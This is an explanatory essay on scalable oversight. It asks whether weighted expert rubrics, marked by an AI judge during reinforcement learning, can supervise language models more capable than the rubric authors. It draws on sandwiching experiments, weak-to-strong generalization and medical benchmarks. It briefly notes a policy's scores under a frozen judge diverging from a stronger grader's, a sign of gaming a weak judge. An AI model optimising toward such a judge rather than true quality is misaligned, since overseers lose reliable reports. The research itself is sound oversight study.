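# Whether expert-written rubrics can supervise AI models that surpass their authors

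## How expert rubrics become a training reward, and what scalable oversight asks for

A rubric is a list of explicit criteria for marking a piece of work. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now use rubrics to test and train their models. With per-item expert rubrics, a specialist such as a cardiologist or a tax lawyer writes a separate list for each prompt and gives each criterion a weight. A second AI model then marks the answers of the model in training against that list. The model trains thousands of times on criteria the specialist wrote once, and it may one day surpass the specialist in the subject. Could the same kind of list still improve the model then, or can the method only pass on, at scale, what specialists already know?

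AI models may soon answer, or already answer, medical questions better than the physicians who write their rubrics. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports results from HealthBench Professional, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside a product for clinicians, while physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. OpenAI built the test and ran its own model on it, and the size of the lead depends a good deal on the set-up. Outside the clinical product, the same model scored 48.1, still above the physicians.

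The dispute depends on the relative strength of three parties. The rubric author writes the criteria, the policy is the model in training, and the judge is the language model that decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The author and judge can each be stronger or weaker than the policy, and an experiment with a strong author and a weak policy addresses a different question from one with a weak author and a strong policy.

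### From a list of criteria to a change in the model

Rubric training grew out of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In that method, a model attempts a mathematics problem or programming task many times, a program checks the final answer or tests the code, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. No program can check a page of medical advice this way. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, replace the checking program with a rubric. They point out that the older method is a special case of theirs, a rubric with a single criterion of weight 1.

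Their experiment used about 20,000 medical prompts and about as many scientific ones, each with 7 to 20 criteria. The policy, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, and its marks became a score between 0 and 1 for each one. A learning algorithm then adjusted the policy to favour the kind of answer that had scored well.

However, AI models rather than specialists wrote those criteria. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics, and o3-mini, another OpenAI model, wrote the scientific ones. Both models were stronger than the policy, and both worked from reference answers that stood in for expert knowledge. Specialists also write rubrics for training. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on expert rubrics, both for following complicated instructions and for multi-step tasks.

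Most of the criteria are what Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, call atomic, meaning that each is either met or not met, with no degrees in between. Gunjal and colleagues add that a judge should be able to mark a criterion without specialist knowledge. That is easiest with a closed criterion, which states the required content, so the judge only has to find it in the answer. An open criterion names a quality, such as correctness, and the judge must work out whether the answer has it.

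Several ways exist of turning the verdicts into one number. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a weighted share. Positive weights go to things an answer should contain, negative weights to faults:

> rubric reward = (sum of the weights of positive criteria met + sum of the absolute weights of negative criteria avoided) ÷ (sum of the absolute weights of all criteria)

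In a hypothetical case, a patient on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. A physician writes four criteria, and the policy produces two answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding | 5 | met | met |
| Suggests paracetamol (acetaminophen) as the safer painkiller | 3 | met | met |
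| Lists signs of bleeding that call for urgent care | 2 | not met | met |
| Tells her to stop or change her warfarin without asking her doctor | −4 | avoided | avoided |

The absolute values of the weights add up to 14. Answer A earns 5 and 3 points for its content and 4 for avoiding the fault, so it scores 12/14, or 0.857. Answer B earns all 14 points and scores 1. A blank answer would score 4/14, or 0.286, because it also avoids the fault.

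The weights are a matter of judgment. Gunjal and colleagues sorted criteria into four classes and weighted them by hand: 1.0 for essential points, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. They phrased the pitfalls positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so that avoiding a fault adds to the score, as in the formula above. In another variant, they gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10 instead of adding up weighted scores.

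Rewards based on long rubrics give credit for partial success because complete success is rare. A model that meets each of 20 criteria 95% of the time, independently, meets all 20 only about 36% of the time. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* counts a task as passed only if the answer meets every criterion, and by that rule the strongest model passed 40.4% of the tasks in one set and 30.8% in another. A pass-or-fail reward would give the same score to an answer that missed one criterion and an answer that missed fifteen. The weighted share of criteria met can give them different scores, which training can use to improve the model.

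The best-known collection of such rubrics is HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI. 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 realistic conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The doctors' rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), and GPT-4.1 grades responses against them.

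HealthBench scores conversations a little differently. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that its weights run from −10 to 10 and that faults subtract points, so a single conversation can score below zero. This matters for a benchmark, because readers compare the totals, but it hardly matters for training because of how the last step, the update, works.

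Both Gunjal's and Mahmoud's teams make the update with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. A raw score of 0.857 is hard to interpret by itself. On an easy prompt it may be poor and on a hard one excellent, so training needs a baseline. An earlier algorithm, PPO, gets its baseline from a second neural network, typically about as large as the policy. GRPO does without that network and takes the average score of the answers that the policy has just written to the same prompt. Each answer then has an advantage:

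> advantage = (the answer's score − the group's average score) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. One further term limits how far a single update can move the policy, and another limits how far the policy can drift from a reference copy of itself.

Suppose answers A and B come from a group of 16, and the other 14 each score 0.5 because they meet only the paracetamol criterion and avoid the fault. The group's average is 0.554. B's advantage is about 3.1 and A's is about 2.1, while the others get −0.37, so the policy moves towards A and B. If the group contained only A and B, the average would be 0.929. A would fall below it, and the update would push the policy away from A, even though the answer and its score had not changed.

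Because of this formula, it makes little difference that HealthBench subtracts points for faults instead of adding points for their absence. For any one prompt, that choice shifts all the scores by the same amount and scales them by the same factor. The formula removes the shift by subtracting the average and removes the scaling by dividing by the standard deviation.

Comparing each answer with the average also has drawbacks. If all 16 answers score 1, each equals the average, and the model learns nothing more from the prompt, even if a better-informed reader might still find much to improve. Every token of an answer (a token is a word or part of one) also receives the same advantage, so if the answer as a whole beat the average, a false statement that no criterion covers becomes more likely along with the rest of it.

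*DeepSeekMath* noted that an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy, and tried retraining the reward model on the policy's newer answers. A specialist's rubric stays the same unless someone revises it.

### Two kinds of shortage

Rubrics save expert time, but it is harder to tell whether they do more than that. The usual name for the problem, "scalable oversight", makes the question less clear because people have used the term for two different shortages.

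The first problem is a shortage of time for evaluation. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which later work cites for the term "scalable oversight", gives the example of a robot that cleans offices. A user could judge the robot's work very well by inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training example. Training therefore has to rely on signs that are quicker to check, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) similarly defines scalable oversight as supervising models effectively "given limited resources and bandwidth".

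Rubrics deal with this shortage rather well. One pass through 20,000 prompts, with 16 answers to each, produces 320,000 answers. At five minutes an answer, a physician would need some 27,000 hours to mark them, or about 13 years of full-time work. If the judge marks each criterion separately, the same pass takes between 2.2 and 6.4 million verdicts. Writing 20,000 rubrics is also a large job, and cost is one reason Gunjal and colleagues gave it to models. But the rubrics only have to be written once, and the judge can then use them to mark any number of further answers from any number of models.

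The second shortage is one of judgment. Even with unlimited time, experts cannot tell which of two answers is better. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human reviewers could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user asked, or whether it is safe to run. Hiring more reviewers would not help much if none of them can follow the code.

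*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists both difficulties as sources of the same problem. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) study only one of them, the case where experts judge outputs well but can review only a few. They leave aside outputs that no human can assess.

Nothing in how rubric training works implies that success with the first shortage will carry over to the second. The judge scores answers against the criteria the author wrote down. If the author could not have told the better answer from the worse one, we need some special reason to expect that her criteria can distinguish them. Perhaps people can describe a good answer that they could not have written, or perhaps the policy learns something broader than the criteria. Each of these claims about authors and models needs its own evidence.

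*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as reliable supervision that remains effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. The argument over rubrics concerns this demanding sense of the term, which requires supervising models well even where they are more capable than their supervisors.

### How to test supervision from below

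Oversight in this sense is hard to test because, if a model is better than every available expert, it is unclear who could check whether the supervision worked. In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested a way around this problem, called sandwiching, which Bowman and colleagues developed in more detail.

Researchers choose a task at which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get the model to do the task reliably. They may use any technique, including help from the model itself, but nothing from experts, not even existing written material. Experts only check the result at the end. Cotra's example is whether people with no clinical training can get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice without asking a clinician or opening a medical textbook. These people are in the position everyone would be in with a model that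 surpassed all human experts, except that here experts can catch the mistakes.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in which participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. Some questions came from school, university and professional exams, and others were about a story of about 5,000 words that participants had five minutes to read. The study used answer keys instead of experts and did not retrain the model. With the assistant's help, participants beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36.

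The experiment was small, with 100 questions and five people per task. The researchers also excluded one person from each task who had scored too high without help to count as a non-expert (84% on the exam questions, against 57% for the others). The experiment is decent evidence that people can draw knowledge out of a model they cannot fully trust, but it gives no evidence on whether they can train one.

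Expert rubrics fit badly into this design because specialists who write the criteria add their knowledge at the start of training, where sandwiching forbids it. A good result then shows that the model learned what the specialists knew. In a properly sandwiched test, medical students might write the criteria, a model that already knows more medicine than they do would train on those criteria, and specialists would then judge whether its answers are better than anything the students could have written.

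Performance gap recovered, introduced by Burns and colleagues, is a standard measure of the size of such an effect. It is calculated from three numbers: the weak supervisor's own performance on a task, the strong model's performance after training on the weak supervisor's labels, and the strong model's performance after training on correct labels, which serves as the ceiling.

> performance gap recovered = (strong model after weak supervision − weak supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − weak supervisor)

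If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the model it trained gets 75%, and the ceiling is 80%, the model has gained 15 of a possible 20 percentage points, so the measure is 0.75. It would be 0 if the model did no better than its supervisor and 1 if the model reached the ceiling. With a rubric author as the supervisor, we would expect a result near 0 if rubrics only pass on what their authors know, while a result well above 0 would mean that the model had surpassed the author.

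The measure's weak point is the ceiling, which requires correct labels. Researchers can therefore compute the measure only on tasks that a person or an answer key can already mark. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that such labels will be missing for tasks that superhuman models solve and humans cannot evaluate.

Ye and Benton use the same fraction in a quite different experiment. They describe their approach as sandwiching, but their expert is a stronger model than the policy and gives feedback during training. In one of their two settings, Claude Haiku 4.5 learns to write plans for research experiments, with the larger Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. Training directly on Opus's scores raised Haiku's results by 18 points, which sets the ceiling. Training on scores from a copy of Haiku raised them by about 7 points, or 39% of that gain.

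Ye and Benton then had the expert model write a rubric to guide the weaker marker. This recovered about 35% of the gap with roughly a thirtieth of the expert's samples, no better than the weaker marker had done with an ordinary prompt. Writing a separate rubric for each task brought no improvement. Fine-tuning the weaker marker on the expert's written feedback closed the whole gap with a tenth of the samples. Their rubrics gave general grading guidance rather than a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria, so the result does not carry over directly to expert rubrics like HealthBench's. It still suggests that writing down an expert's standards can lose much of what the expert knows, even when the expert's time is the only thing in short supply.

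### Three other proposals

Researchers have designed alternatives to rubrics with the shortage of human judgment in mind. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two models take turns making short statements about a question, after which a human judges which gave the most true and useful information. Recursive reward modeling builds on the research programme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). People train assistant models to help them evaluate the work of other models, and supervise the assistants in the same way. Burns and colleagues studied weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model trains on a weaker supervisor's imperfect labels, in the hope that the labels will bring out what the strong model already knows instead of teaching it the supervisor's mistakes.

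## The case that rubrics can supervise models beyond their authors

All three proposals assume that people will at some point be unable to judge a model's work directly. Someone more hopeful about rubrics can reply that this point is further off than it looks, for four reasons. First, recognising a good answer takes less skill than writing one, so a specialist's criteria may describe better answers than she could write. Second, one policy trains on criteria from hundreds of specialists, who together know more than any one of them. Third, judges improve with each generation of models, and the same criteria stay usable. Fourth, a policy can learn to meet every criterion every time, which no specialist does.

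### Describing an answer one could not write

An editor can list what a good biography needs without being able to write one. A rubric's author likewise only has to say what a good answer contains, and training then searches the policy's attempts for answers that contain it. Researchers have measured the same difference between judging and producing answers in language models, and they call it the generation-verification gap.

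Rubric training works, at least when the rubric's author is stronger than the small model being trained. Gunjal and colleagues compared it with training in which the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 without any criteria. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Criteria written for each prompt did better than a fixed list of four general criteria. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and the HealthBench test, so part of the 31% may come from answers that suit that judge. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond doesn't have this problem because the questions have an answer key.

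Another experiment by Gunjal and colleagues bears more directly on whether an expert's criteria can teach a model more than the expert's answers. Many HealthBench conversations come with both a clinician-approved ideal answer and a list of criteria written by doctors. The researchers trained the same policy in several ways on about 3,500 conversations and tested each version on 1,000 others.

| How the policy trained | HealthBench score |
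|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10, no criteria | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10 against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written criteria, no reference answers | 32.0% |
| Doctors' criteria | 34.8% |
| Model-written criteria based on reference answers | 35.9% |

With reinforcement learning, training on the doctors' criteria beat training on the reference answers by 3.1 points. The advantage looks real but modest, and the test probably favoured the criteria a little, because it also consists of doctors' criteria. Imitating the experts gave the worst result, 14 points below training on the criteria. That comparison is less fair and exaggerates the value of criteria, because imitation is a different method from reinforcement learning, and even a bare rating from 1 to 10 did better than imitation.

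A different task, writing research plans, gave a clearer case of a policy overtaking its rubric's author. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained models on this task. Meta's Llama-4-Maverick extracted a research goal, a list of criteria and a reference plan from each of a set of published papers, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 picked the ten best criteria. The main policy was the open model Qwen3-30B, and the judge was a frozen copy of it from before training. The judge therefore had no more knowledge of research than the policy, but only the judge had access to the criteria. A criterion counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan also satisfied seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws.

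A smaller run trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with Qwen3-30B as its judge, and Claude Sonnet 4 graded the results. The policy's plans met 12.0% of the criteria before training and 29.7% after. Llama's reference plans met only 24.1%, even though Llama had access to the paper and the criteria. Goel and colleagues describe the reference plans as vague, so they were easy to beat. Still, Llama had evidently written criteria that it could not meet itself, and a smaller model learned to meet more of them.

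Human experts also preferred the results of the main run. Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning researchers, from graduate students to senior practitioners, who spent 225 hours comparing plans from before and after training. Three researchers compared the plans for each of 100 research goals. The researchers preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons, and where all three agreed, they chose it 31 times out of 33. The average rating rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The researchers also considered 84% of the rubric criteria necessary for a good plan. However, they more often found the untrained model's plans simpler to carry out and clearer about what to do.

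Llama also had the advantage of hindsight in this experiment, because it wrote its criteria after reading how the research had turned out. *CLR-voyance* (2026) applies the same idea to hospital care. A model writes criteria for a clinical decision while it can see what later happened to the patient, under instructions never to mention those later events in the rubric. An author who knows the outcome may be able to grade a more skilled model that doesn't, but this method needs cases whose outcomes are already known.

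### Hundreds of authors, one policy

HealthBench Professional, the test on which GPT-5.4 outscored doctors, covers 28 medical specialties and had contributions from 190 physicians in 50 countries, according to OpenMFM's summary of the benchmark's paper (*HealthBench Professional*, 2026). A single model can train on criteria from all 28 specialties, which no physician has mastered. That could matter a good deal for a patient with heart failure, kidney disease and depression, whose three specialists may each know little about the others' drugs.

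Pooling can also cancel out individual mistakes. Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), in *HealthBench Professional*, report that three or more physicians wrote and adjudicated each rubric. Suppose, as a simplification, that three physicians vote on whether a criterion is correct, that each is right 80% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent:

> chance that the majority is right = 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

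With eleven physicians, the chance rises to about 0.99. A rubric could therefore be more reliable than any of the people who wrote it, even if none of them learned anything new.

Some of what a model learns from a pool of criteria carries over to other fields. Goel and colleagues trained one model only on medical research goals and found that its plans improved by 15% for machine learning and by 17.5% for a mixture of sciences that included physics and economics. On that mixture, it did better than the model trained on those sciences. Three much stronger AI models graded the plans, without human experts, and their grades matched human preferences only loosely on individual plans. The most likely explanation for the improvement is that criteria from any field teach habits such as checking for confounding factors.

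Mercor goes further and claims that demand for human expertise grows as models become more capable. The company sells that expertise to AI developers, so its forecast is weak evidence. Even an accurate forecast wouldn't show that rubrics can supervise models that surpass their authors, since developers might buy more expertise because the older criteria had stopped being useful.

### Better judges for the same criteria

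A developer can keep a rubric and replace the judge. HealthBench launched with GPT-4.1 as its judge, while HealthBench Professional uses the more capable GPT-5.4. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written answers to medical questions, repeated OpenAI's check of GPT-4.1 on 3,000 examples. It found that the model agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with one another (0.707 versus 0.681, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers who did the coding for the study had no clinical expertise, but with the judge's help they could check Google's answers against 41,180 criteria.

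Criteria are also a help to judges that know little. Gunjal and colleagues took some 3,000 answers that clinicians had approved and had o3, an OpenAI model, make a worse version of each, for instance by removing a safety warning. Judges of every size picked the better version more often when they had a rubric, and the smallest judges gained most. The researchers then trained policies with four different judges:

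| Judge | Policy's score, judge without criteria | Policy's score, judge using criteria | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 22.0% | 26.7% | 4.7 |
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 24.9% | 25.0% | 0.1 |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 25.4% | 26.2% | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% | 2.6 |

The smallest judge gained the most here too, and with criteria it trained a better policy than GPT-4o-mini did without them. Gains were uneven in between, and the 14-billion-parameter judge gained almost nothing. These results show a strong author making up for a weak judge, whereas the hopeful argument depends on a judge getting more out of the same criteria as it improves.

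Whether that can happen depends on the kind of criterion. With a closed criterion, such as one requiring a warning about bleeding, a better judge will miss the warning less often but has nothing more to find. With an open criterion, such as "contains no false statements", a judge with more medical knowledge can catch more errors even though the wording stays the same. Goel and colleagues' seven guidelines are open in this sense. The small policy's score fell from 29.7% to 19.8% when they dropped the guidelines and kept only the specific criteria, and to 20.9% when they did the reverse. When they replaced a 4-billion-parameter judge with the 30-billion-parameter one, the policy's score rose from 21.7% to 23.3%, though the second run was also longer.

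### Meeting every criterion

Specialists do not always do what they know they should. Suppose a doctor's answer has an 80% chance of meeting each of 11 criteria, and the chances are independent. She will then meet all 11 about 9% of the time. A policy that starts with the same 80% chance does no better on a single answer, but in a group of 16 answers there is a 76% chance that at least one meets every criterion. The training update then makes answers like that one more likely. After enough rounds, the policy can routinely meet all 11 criteria, which the doctor does only occasionally.

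Doctors do in fact fall far short of doctors' criteria. On HealthBench Professional, The Decoder reported, they scored 43.7 against 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, even though each of the 525 tasks went to a physician in the matching specialty. The physicians worked without AI. OpenMFM gives the results for each kind of task:

| Task | Physicians | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians |
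|---|---|---|---|
| Care consultations | 42.7 | about 51.0 | 51.0 |
| Writing and documentation | 32.1 | 34.6 | 64.1 |
| Medical research | 56.3 | 58.1 | 67.0 |

Newer models have extended the lead. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 63.4 for GPT-6 Astra, 60.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 60.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 63.4 may need correcting. OpenAI revised the model's HealthBench values later that month because of a misconfiguration, according to the change log in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

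The size of the lead is open to doubt, partly because GPT-5.4 graded the test, including its own answers. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.8 when Anthropic used another of its own models as judge, and 56.4 when OpenAI used GPT-5.4. A bias of about that size, 3.4 points, could not explain a 15-point lead. The choice of tasks probably worked against the models, because Soskin Hicks and colleagues included extra conversations that recent OpenAI models had handled badly. On the difficult cases from ordinary clinical use, physicians and the model were statistically tied.

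OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) also describes a comparison judged by physicians rather than a model. One group of physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and web access, and a separate panel of physicians compared them with models' answers. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher on every quality it considered, including accuracy, and found fewer failures in them, such as missed warning signs. OpenAI was again testing its own product, but the result makes it hard to attribute the models' lead to the use of a model as judge. Models had also been gaining on physicians before these tests. The Decoder reported that on the original HealthBench, doctors could improve 2024 models' answers by editing them, but by April 2025 unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored those of physicians.

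Doctors still lead in work closer to their ordinary practice. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compares primary care physicians with an AI system in live consultations, using a separate rubric for each case. The physicians scored 85.3 and the system 68.8. Physicians and system did equally well at triage, but the physicians were much better at catching warning signs (86.7 to 66.7).

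### Better performance and greater knowledge

The main reply to this argument is that a model can beat experts' written answers on the experts' own criteria without knowing anything the experts don't. Such a model exceeds their performance, because its answers meet their standards more often than theirs do, but it exceeds their knowledge only if it is right about matters on which they are wrong or have no view. To supervise a model on those matters, training has to reward it for being right about them.

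The earlier example of the patient on warfarin shows why this is difficult. Answer B met all four of the physician's criteria and scored 1. Suppose answer C also meets them and adds that several days of regular paracetamol can strengthen the effect of warfarin too, so the patient should ask for an earlier blood test. The addition is correct and useful, but C also scores 1, so training would not favor it over B. Suppose answer D goes further and advises against paracetamol for this reason. It loses 3 of the 14 points and scores 0.786, so in a group with B and C, training would push the policy away from it. Many doctors know about this interaction, so a better rubric could take it into account, but nobody can write a criterion about an interaction that no doctor has discovered.

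The breakdown of HealthBench Professional scores suggests that much of the models' lead over physicians has little to do with medical knowledge. The gap was by far the largest in writing and documentation, where ChatGPT for Clinicians scored twice as high as the physicians. GPT-5.4 alone scored 34.6 on those tasks, barely more than the physicians. ChatGPT for Clinicians presumably has the same medical knowledge as GPT-5.4, so most of that gap must come from how it searches for material and presents its answers. In consultations, which depend more on clinical judgment, the lead was about 8 points, and ChatGPT for Clinicians did no better than GPT-5.4. The benchmark also compares finished models, so it cannot show how much of their ability came from training on rubrics.

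This reply weakens the argument from consistency most, because a policy that meets every criterion every time is still only doing what the authors asked for. But consistency can matter a lot in long tasks. Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time has a 13% chance of completing a 200-step task without a mistake. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 82%. A policy that reliable could finish work that no expert finishes, even if an expert could have checked every step. That might satisfy anyone who wants useful models, but it does not help with steps that experts cannot check.

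Pooling holds up better, up to a point. A model that knew everything any doctor knows would surpass every living doctor, and nothing in the reply shows that rubrics could not supervise it all the way there. They would do less well where specialties meet. If no cardiologist or psychiatrist knows how two of their drugs interact, neither will write a criterion about it. And voting only removes mistakes that people make independently. Suppose the whole profession shares a misconception, so that each physician has only a 40% chance of being right:

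> chance that the majority is right = 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.352

Here three physicians do worse than one, and adding more makes the result worse still.

Better judges can extend supervision beyond the rubric author's knowledge, because they can apply an open criterion to penalise mistakes that the author would have missed. But the extra knowledge then comes from the judge, and somebody has to establish that the judge is right. Agreement with physicians cannot establish this, because a judge that was right where physicians were wrong would agree with them less. The advice that judges should be able to mark criteria without specialist knowledge is sensible for small judges, but it also rules out using a judge's extra knowledge. Developers of the most capable models have a further difficulty because, as Goel and colleagues note, they have no stronger judge available. In that team's experiment,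 a frozen copy of the policy graded the policy during training. The scores kept rising, but after about 120 training steps they began to diverge from those given by Claude Sonnet 4.

The argument from recognition partly holds. OpenAI's panel of physicians preferred a model's answers to those of other physicians, so doctors can evidently recognise better answers than they tend to write. But the panel could read the answers first, while a rubric writer normally has to say what a good answer contains before the model being trained has written it. OpenAI narrows this gap by having physicians review example answers from its models and turning their feedback into criteria. A physician may find a point in a model's answer that she would not have thought of, confirm it, and add it to the rubric. Her criteria could then go beyond what she knew at the start, though not beyond what she can confirm.

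Gunjal and colleagues came closest to testing an author no stronger than the policy. In one run, Qwen-7B-Instruct wrote the criteria without reference answers. It is the same size as the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, and differs mainly in having already been trained to follow instructions. The policy scored 31.9%, compared with 34.2% when GPT-4o wrote the criteria and 23.9% in the earlier run without criteria. So an author with roughly the policy's own medical knowledge produced most of the improvement seen with GPT-4o's criteria. The test used criteria written by doctors, who knew more than the author, much as sandwiching requires.

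This is the best evidence in these experiments that criteria can improve a model without adding to its knowledge. Goel and colleagues also say their training may only bring out abilities the model already had. If so, a rubric might also bring out knowledge its author lacks. But Gunjal and colleagues' policy had not yet learned to answer questions as an assistant does, so it could gain a good deal from better answering habits alone. Its judge, GPT-4o-mini, was also stronger than the policy. Neither team trained a policy whose knowledge clearly exceeded that of both its rubric author and its judge.

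## The case that rubrics only pass on what experts already know

A sceptic can accept all of these results and still doubt that rubrics could supervise a model that knows more than any specialist. On this view, rubric training is a kind of copying. It can greatly improve a weak model, and may even make it better than each of the specialists it learns from. But the model's score does not go up when it discovers something that none of them knows.

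### Answers that are better than the rubric

The physician's rubric for the patient on warfarin shows the limit of this copying. Answer C gave the same advice as B but added that regular paracetamol can strengthen warfarin's effect, and answer D advised against paracetamol for that reason. Suppose the physician did not know about this interaction. Suppose also, for the sake of the example, that D recommends another painkiller and is right to, because research published after the physician wrote her criteria favours it for patients like this one.

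If these four answers form one training group, they receive the scores and advantages below. The last two columns show the results with the physician's two largest weights swapped, so that suggesting paracetamol earns 5 points and the warning about ibuprofen earns 3.

| Answer | Score, paracetamol worth 3 | Advantage | Score, paracetamol worth 5 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.857 | −0.58 | 0.857 | −0.12 |
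| B | 1 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.86 |
| C | 1 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.86 |
| D | 0.786 | −1.35 | 0.643 | −1.59 |
| Group average | 0.911 | | 0.875 | |

C again gains nothing over B. If one good answer in fifty contains C's insight, 49 of every 50 good answers that training reinforces will lack it. D, the best of the four, ranks last, behind even A, which left out the signs of bleeding. With the second set of weights, D earns only 9 of the 14 points, and training discourages it more strongly. A model therefore loses more by correcting advice that the physician considers more important.

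Specialists also misjudge how much each requirement should count, even on matters they understand. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined 48 expert-written rubrics from two benchmarks in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*. Ten of the rubrics gave more weight to requirements that a panel of experts judged less essential. A second group of experts can catch such mistakes, but not a misconception that the whole profession shares.

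Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, put the problem of missing criteria into mathematical form. They assume that an answer's true value is a weighted sum over some complete set of criteria, of which the rubric contains only a part. They then prove a limit on how far the rubric can lead training astray:

> error in the update ≤ (sensitivity of the policy) × (total weight of the missing criteria)

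The error is the distance between the actual training update and the one the complete set would produce. The sensitivity measures how strongly the probabilities of answers respond to small changes in the model. A rubric that omits little of importance can therefore do only limited damage, which is reassuring about answers like C as long as the missing insights are minor. The proof does not cover answers like D, because it assumes that every criterion in the rubric is correct and correctly weighted.

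In some fields, the criteria missing from a rubric may account for much of what makes work good. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) argues that a rubric fixes its dimensions in advance, while good creative writing can succeed in ways no evaluator anticipated. A novel that broke a rule to good effect would be in the same position as answer D.

### Judging before the results are in

Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) make a more general version of this argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They object to any reward based on what they call human prejudgement, where an expert judges an action without seeing its consequences. They write that this "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", because the agent cannot discover strategies that the human rater fails to appreciate. To get past this ceiling, they propose grounded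 rewards, which come from the effects of the agent's actions. A health assistant might learn from its user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a system that designs materials might learn from measurements of their strength.

Raters can supervise a model only up to the quality they can recognize, which may be well above what they can produce themselves. A rubric's author normally sets the criteria before seeing the answer, so she is limited to what she can think of in advance.

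With grounded rewards, D would earn the higher reward if patients who followed its advice had fewer bleeds and less knee pain, whatever the physician believed. People can supply such rewards too. Silver and Sutton give the example of a user who reports how bad a headache is. They expect an assistant that learns from such reports to do better than one that learns from an expert's opinion of the treatment.

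Silver and Sutton's evidence comes mainly from games and mathematics. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, found strategies that changed how people play. AlphaProof, which proves theorems, began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more while a proof system checked its work. Both programs went beyond human examples, but in games and formal proofs the rules immediately determine whether an attempt has succeeded. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems of this kind never extended to open-ended problems with poorly defined rewards. The evidence therefore gives stronger support to their claim that grounded rewards can lead to new knowledge than to their claim that expert judgment cannot.

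Grounded rewards can be hard to obtain in medicine. Suppose that one painkiller causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients on warfarin and another in 1%. A conventional trial would need about 2,300 patients on each drug to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Rubric training compares 16 answers to a single prompt within minutes. Nobody could test those answers by giving 16 comparable patients different advice, several pieces of it bad, and recording who bleeds. Developers can use quicker signals, such as a blood test of clotting, but someone then has to decide how well the test reflects the patient's health.

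Outcomes also do not determine what people want from a model. Silver and Sutton concede that pursuing a single measured signal does not seem like a way to build a general-purpose assistant that users can steer. They suggest choosing signals based on the user's goal and adjusting that choice over time based on the user's satisfaction. Experts could contribute by naming the results that matter, such as keeping the patient's clotting within a safe range, without specifying the advice that achieves them.

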